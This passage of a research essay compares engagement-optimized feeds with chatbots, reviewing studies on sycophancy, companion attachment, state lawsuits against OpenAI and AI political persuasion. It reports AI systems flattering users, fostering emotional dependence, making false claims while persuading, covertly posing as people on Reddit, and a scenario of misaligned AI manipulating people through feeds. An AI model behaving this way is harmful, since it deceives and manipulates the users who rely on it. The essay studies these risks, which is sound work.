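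The higher quality ratings make user surveys a less promising fix. On Twitter, users didn't prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose for them, so asking them what they wanted could have improved the feed. In this study, people preferred the replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship. A company that replaced clicks with satisfaction ratings would still reward sycophancy, at least if it asked right after the conversation. It might learn more by asking a month later whether the advice had turned out well.

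### Attachment over several weeks

Guingrich and Graziano point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that people have reported forming friendships and even mentorships with companion chatbots such as Replika. Emotional dependence would build up over many conversations, so testing for it requires more than one chat.

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week randomized trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and whether the conversations were personal. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

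The trial found no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this doesn't show that heavy use caused harm, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The trial also could have missed smaller effects. With about 327 people using each mode, a simple comparison of two modes could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.22 SD or larger, though adjusting for people's earlier answers would make it more sensitive. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial couldn't measure how using one compares with not using one.

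*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports longer-term trials that varied the assistant's personality more directly. The researchers used a steering vector, which is a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The trait was relationship-seeking, meaning how much the AI tried to form a social and emotional bond with the user, and the researchers could set its strength to any level.

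Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend, and wanting its company in the future were all highest at a moderate dose of 0.5. At the full dose of 1, people liked the AI less and became less attached. This suggests that a company optimizing for engagement would avoid a clingy assistant but end up near the dose that produces the most attachment, possibly without anyone at the company intending to make users attached.

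People enjoyed the relationship-seeking AI at first, but over time its appeal faded compared with an AI that avoided forming a bond, which they came to like more. The relationship-seeking AI still increased their distress at separation and their demand for future companionship, even as they felt less understood by it.

People therefore wanted the AI more while enjoying it less, which is close to the gap between engagement and value that Kleinberg and colleagues describe for feeds. This finding is the best evidence here that a chat model can change what people want. But the paper distinguishes this pattern from severe addiction, in which people pursue something despite harm to their health or livelihood. A week-long A/B test would be a poor way to detect the problem, since it could mostly record the early enjoyment.

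### What companies gain from longer conversations

A company's reasons to pursue engagement depend on how it earns money from an assistant. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 300 messages, which cost the company one cent each to answer. The company keeps $17. If longer conversations double the number of messages, it keeps only $14, so encouraging them pays off only if it leaves the company with over 21% more subscribers.

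Now suppose a free user sees advertising worth two cents per message, and each message costs the company one cent. The company keeps $3 at 300 messages a month and $6 at 600. Each extra message adds to its profit, as each extra minute does on a feed.

Subscriptions therefore weaken the incentive to prolong conversations, but the company still needs people to renew. Cheng and colleagues found that a single sycophantic conversation made people more inclined to come back, so a subscription business could have a reason to flatter its customers even if it has no reason to keep them talking.

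Flattery is less likely to succeed when people use an assistant for work. A programmer finds out fairly quickly whether code runs, and a company can train a coding model by running its code instead of asking whether people liked it. Engagement training can also conflict with this kind of use. The seventh version of Meta's character model scored 50.5% on a hard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the model it started from, and 66.6% on a basic programming test, compared with 86.0%. Nie and colleagues don't separate the effect of pursuing engagement from that of training on casual conversation, but a company selling to programmers couldn't accept losses this large.

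Many people use the same assistant for both practical tasks and personal advice. OpenAI said in 2025 that using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" had become much more common within a year. In Meta's heart experiment, the reward had its largest effect in emotional conversations of this kind. An assistant could therefore be reliable for programming but sycophantic about a quarrel, because a programmer's tests catch errors, while a person asking about a quarrel has no similar way to check the answer.

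Companies that make companion products have the strongest incentive to optimize for engagement, since people come for the conversation and have no task to finish. Meta, which offers companion characters, also earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Nie and colleagues note that the methods of other companion companies, such as Character.AI and Replika, remain opaque.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

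On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. They claim ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, coached people to harm themselves, and helped users plan violent attacks.

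The states' suits against OpenAI rely on consumer protection law, as many of the social media cases did. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults in a reckless pursuit of profit. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, connects the suits to Meta's settlement over children's safety that summer. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia in September, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

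OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards. It said no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

The states will have to prove their claims, and the research on sycophancy supports only some of them. It is plausible, given that research, that an agreeable assistant gains people's trust and strengthens their belief that they are right. The research doesn't show that ChatGPT caused a particular delusion, suicide or attack, since Cheng and colleagues studied minor conflicts to avoid putting participants at risk. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI confirms that it once trained on user approval and released a sycophantic model despite its testers' doubts.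 But it withdrew that model within days, and the account contains no evidence that it wanted to keep people talking longer. Internal records of which reward signals OpenAI used, and what it knew about their effects, would be much better evidence on that point.

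## Whether conversation changes minds more than a feed does

Researchers have instructed chatbots to change people's political opinions and measured the effect, but almost nobody has done the same with a feed. One conversation can change an opinion several times more than weeks of using a different feed. However, researchers pay people to take part in these conversations. When a chatbot instead included political arguments during eight weeks of ordinary use, people's opinions barely changed.

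### One conversation with a chatbot told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 707 issues. Chats lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two turns and still be paid.

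Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants moved 9.4 points toward the position the model argued for. Those who had disagreed with that position at the start moved 15.2 points.

Much of this effect doesn't seem to need a conversation. Some participants only read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, and the reported differences imply that these messages moved opinions by about 7 points. Chatting with the same model added 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message, but a smaller experiment can easily miss a gain of about three points.

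Chatbots can also affect how people feel about candidates. Before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found larger effects on candidate preference than video advertisements typically have. They also ran similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign.

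Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because people who believe them rarely change their minds. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes this result as far better than earlier attempts. The experiment had no human persuaders, though, so it doesn't show that a well-informed person would have done worse.

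A newer set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), did compare chatbots with people, including professionals. The 6,923 participants exchanged messages with a human persuader or an AI, without being told which. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

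| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The experiment measured real behavior, but the stakes were tiny. The canvassers also had to persuade strangers in writing, without the face-to-face contact that may help them in their usual job.

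Chatbots can persuade by voice too. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, describes a trial in which an AI phoned about 4,300 Americans and tried to change their political views. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive, and the results varied by topic and person.

### What personal data adds

Suppose the tennis fan opposes a new tax. A chatbot could argue for the tax in general terms or tailor its argument to the fan's age, party and reasons for opposing it. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of using such data. They put each participant's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions. They also trained models on conversations that included this information and nine facts about the participant, and they used all of it to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

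They also measured what other changes to the chatbot were worth:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personal data, average of all three methods | 0.43 |
| Persuasion training, companies' finished models | 0.63 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Persuasion training, open models | 2.32 |
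| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

Persuasion training here means using a reward model to choose the reply predicted to change the participant's opinion the most. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them probably comes from differences in post-training.

Personal data added about a fifth as much as the instruction to use facts. Its effect was above zero (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64 points), but no single method of using the data added more than one point. A chatbot without a profile can still respond to what a participant writes during the chat, so these figures measure only the additional effect of the profile.

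Comparing an AI that has personal data with a human can't isolate the value of the data, because the two also differ in other ways. This may explain why some experiments seem to show a larger benefit from personal data. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, GPT-4 changed people's opinions in short online debates more often than human opponents did when it had demographic information about the people it was debating. It may have done better mainly because it wrote more or knew more.

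Lin and colleagues told their models to tailor arguments to each participant's stated preferences, and a later analysis of the conversations ranked personalization as the most effective strategy. They then ran a fourth experiment that included a group without tailored replies. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) lists that experiment among the studies in which personalization did not help. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear gain from tailoring.

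Data other than demographics might help more. *Personalized to Persuade* suggests using personality traits or moral values, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites research in which messages matched to people's personalities or values did better than generic ones. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an analysis of 57 studies in which tailored printed health materials were better at changing behavior.

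Still, knowing the user seems to matter much less in political argument than in recommendation. In the Netflix model, targeting accounted for about two-fifths of the gap in viewing between subscribers who got a recommendation and those who didn't. The difference makes sense if people vary more in which films they enjoy than in which facts they find convincing.

### More claims, whether or not they are true

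In the 2025 experiments, each additional fact-checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. This was only a correlation, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested the idea more directly in 2026 by limiting the AI to roughly the length and speed of elite debaters' replies. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI without these limits produced 294 words in under a second. With the limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

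The limit reduced both the number of words and the number of claims, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can deliver, and there is little sign that it has special insight into how people think.

The information doesn't have to be correct to persuade. Fact-checking software rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate, but for the newer version of GPT-4o, that share fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasized facts and evidence. Persuasion training also made the open models slightly less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. This suggests the falsehoods were mostly a byproduct of producing more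 claims.

Participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell which persuaders made more false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

A chatbot can spread conspiracy theories as well as weaken them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with AI models about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The models substantially raised or lowered belief, depending on their instructions. They became much less effective at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told them to use only accurate information, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. A later correction could also reverse the increase in belief. These results are encouraging, but they mean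 the protection depends largely on the companies that train and deploy the models.

### How long the effect lasts

The reduction in conspiracy beliefs persisted for two months. Political opinions seem to revert faster. About a third of the shift in Lin and colleagues' experiment remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. In the 2025 British experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

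The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 2,782 of the participants rated their opinions again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

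An effect that is still detectable after many months is hard to explain as politeness toward the researchers. But the effect is small, so the long-run influence of chatbots may depend mostly on how often people have conversations like these. None of these experiments tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

### Why the comparison with feeds is uneven

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that one openly persuasive conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations (SD). Switching on X's algorithm for seven weeks moved political attitudes by 0.12 SD, and following progressive creators for several months moved policy views by about 0.1 SD. By these figures, one conversation has at least three times the effect of weeks or months on social media.

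But the experiments differ in almost every other way. In a typical chatbot experiment, researchers choose one opinion, instruct the model to argue about it, pay people to focus on the conversation, and ask about that opinion right afterward. In a feed experiment, political posts compete for attention with recipes and jokes, and researchers ask about broader attitudes weeks later.

The 200-word messages give a rough idea of how much these conditions matter. If opinions on the 0-to-100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, which is plausible, the messages' 7-point shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Reading a short text under the conditions of a chatbot experiment would then have twice the effect of X's algorithm, without any conversation. It also matters when the effect is measured. If the effect of Kalla's persuasive conversation faded as much as the AI's effect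 did in the 2026 follow-up, only about 0.05 standard deviations would remain after several months.

Kalla's main experiment tested a chatbot under conditions much closer to those of a feed. He gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

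| Treatment | Shift in attitude | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |

The hidden arguments had an effect similar in size to that of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which reduced polarization by 0.027 SD, although that study measured a different attitude. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

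The 0.034 estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be zero or twice as large. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them could reliably detect only effects of about 0.12 SD or more, or perhaps half that if Kalla adjusted for people's earlier opinions. A single economic policy may also come up rarely in ordinary use, which would have given the chatbot few chances to argue about it. A company that wanted to influence its users could push on many subjects at once, or steer conversations toward the one it cared about.

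### Reaching people who didn't ask

In the 2026 US midterm elections, some political campaigns tried to start these conversations themselves by using AI to text voters. One such system can hold thousands of conversations in a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of the voters contacted replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

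Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Even if each long conversation had a one-in-five chance of changing a vote, close to Kalla's 21 points, the campaign would gain only 34 to 68 votes. A feed that shifted everyone's choice between two equally popular candidates by 0.03 SD would gain about 1,500. No trial has shown that a feed has this effect on votes, but a small effect on every voter can easily change more votes than a large effect on the few who have long conversations.

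Other evidence also suggests that few people accept an invitation to discuss politics with an AI. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people agreed to do so. Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That would be a useful but modest saving for a campaign.

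Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Linch reports that the accounts, which posed as people such as a rape victim and a trauma counselor, changed minds more often than about 98% of human users. However, these readers had asked for counterarguments, even though they hadn't agreed to hear them from a machine.

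Influence operations aimed at the general public have done much worse. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached a sizable real audience. DiResta (2026) finds in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether these campaigns change public opinion.

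Far more people go to chatbots on their own initiative. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and 42% of those users said they used them to search for information. Millions of Americans ask chatbots about elections, and some chatbots have recommended candidates. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice has already given it their attention, which campaigns struggle to get.

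Two experiments suggest that such advice can change behavior. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2,012 people chose books, some of which were sponsored. If they had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. In the condition with the weakest promotion, 22% did. When an AI promoted the sponsored books in conversation, 61% picked one, and when it did so more subtly, 41% did. Influencing this choice is much easier than changing a political opinion, because most people have no firm preference between unfamiliar books, but it is also much closer to what recommenders do.

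In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly assigned some to talk with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. Most of them asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally advised them to cut back. The conversations changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but had little effect on their understanding of economics or their explanations for inflation.

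### Forecasts of superhuman persuasion

On October 25, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he expected AI "to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before" it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*).

*OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (The Decoder, 2025) argues that events in 2025 proved Altman right. After the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Clark wrote in *Import AI 462* (2026) that AI "can decisively out-persuade humans" and warned that whoever controls it could change society. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose models were among the most persuasive in those experiments. In October 2026, Elon Musk predicted that many people, possibly including himself, would be "one-shotted" by super-persuasive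 superintelligences.

Others are more skeptical. Linch, writing for the research organization Forethought, places current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in general, including skills such as building relationships and attracting attention. He gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks persuading someone is easier than getting their attention or changing a settled view. Tadepalli says that success in experiments has not carried over to the real world at all.

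Altman's forecast has come true for one task, written conversation with willing strangers, where AI is more persuasive than the best humans researchers could recruit. The advantage disappears when the AI is limited to human typing speed, but chatbots in ordinary use don't have that limit. The forecast remains unproven for persuasion in the wider sense that Linch describes.

Some of the skeptics' evidence is weak as well. Tadepalli points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated ads in the midterms, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But an ad is not a conversation, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. The low reply rate to campaign texts is better evidence because it measures the problem directly.

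### Whether the record of feeds should lower the forecasts

Experience with feeds suggests that forecasts about chatbots' power to change minds should be more modest. For more than a decade, platforms have had detailed records on billions of people and have chosen much of what they see, yet the measured effects on political attitudes are small. If machines could easily change minds using individual data, feeds should have done it by now.

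Simon takes a similar view and expects attention and settled opinions to limit AI as well. The Chinese commentary in 虎嗅网 adds that people have feared every new communication technology and usually overestimated its effects. Even Hackenburg and colleagues, who report the strongest results for AI, write that limited attention and existing attitudes have long held back mass persuasion, and that AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle.

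The argument is weak where it assumes that feeds would have changed political opinions if they could. Platforms optimized for engagement, so we can learn more from their record about the audience than about what a system designed to persuade could do. People ignore most political messages, hear from many other sources and often return to their earlier opinions, whatever kind of machine is involved. The low reply rates and fading effects in the chatbot evidence are consistent with this.

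The usual reason given for expecting conversation to change minds more than a feed does is that recommenders can only choose among existing posts, while a chatbot can write, argue, remember and plan. Experiments have tested some of these abilities more than others.

A chatbot can argue for any position and answer a person's objections. In the 2025 experiments, conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message. But feeds already contain many posts that people wrote to persuade others, so a chatbot's ability to write persuasive text is a smaller change than it may seem.

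**Memory** has so far added little to an AI's influence. Giving the AI a profile of the user added less than half a point to its persuasiveness in political arguments. *Tailored to you* (2026) also cites a long-term trial in which personalization had no effect on how appealing people found an AI or on their social and emotional health. But a short list of facts about someone contains much less information than a record of years of private conversations, and nobody has tested how persuasive an AI would be with such a record.

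**Planning** is the least tested of the four. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* argues that AI has a lot of room to improve because it can learn from millions of conversations which strategies work on similar people. Hackenburg and colleagues tried a small version of this in 2025, using a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to pick the best of at least 12 replies at each turn. They think the method could do better, since it only chose between replies that followed the same instructions. It also worked on one short conversation at a time, while the worrying case is a system that plans over months. Recommenders can plan to some extent too, as Kuaishou's system for increasing return visits shows.

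*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI could influence someone through their allies, their social media and nearly everything else they read, even if they tried to avoid it. None of these experiments cover that possibility. Such an AI would not need anyone to reply to a text message, but it would have to control feeds as well as conversations. Tadepalli explicitly excludes an AI in charge of a platform from his skeptical argument.

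The record of feeds is therefore a good reason to doubt that chatbots will soon change the politics of people who never asked them for an opinion, but a much weaker reason to doubt their influence on people who ask for advice and trust the answer. Users can lose that trust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when participants thought it was politically biased. But this protects users only if they can tell that an assistant is biased, and the participants in the 2026 experiments could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.
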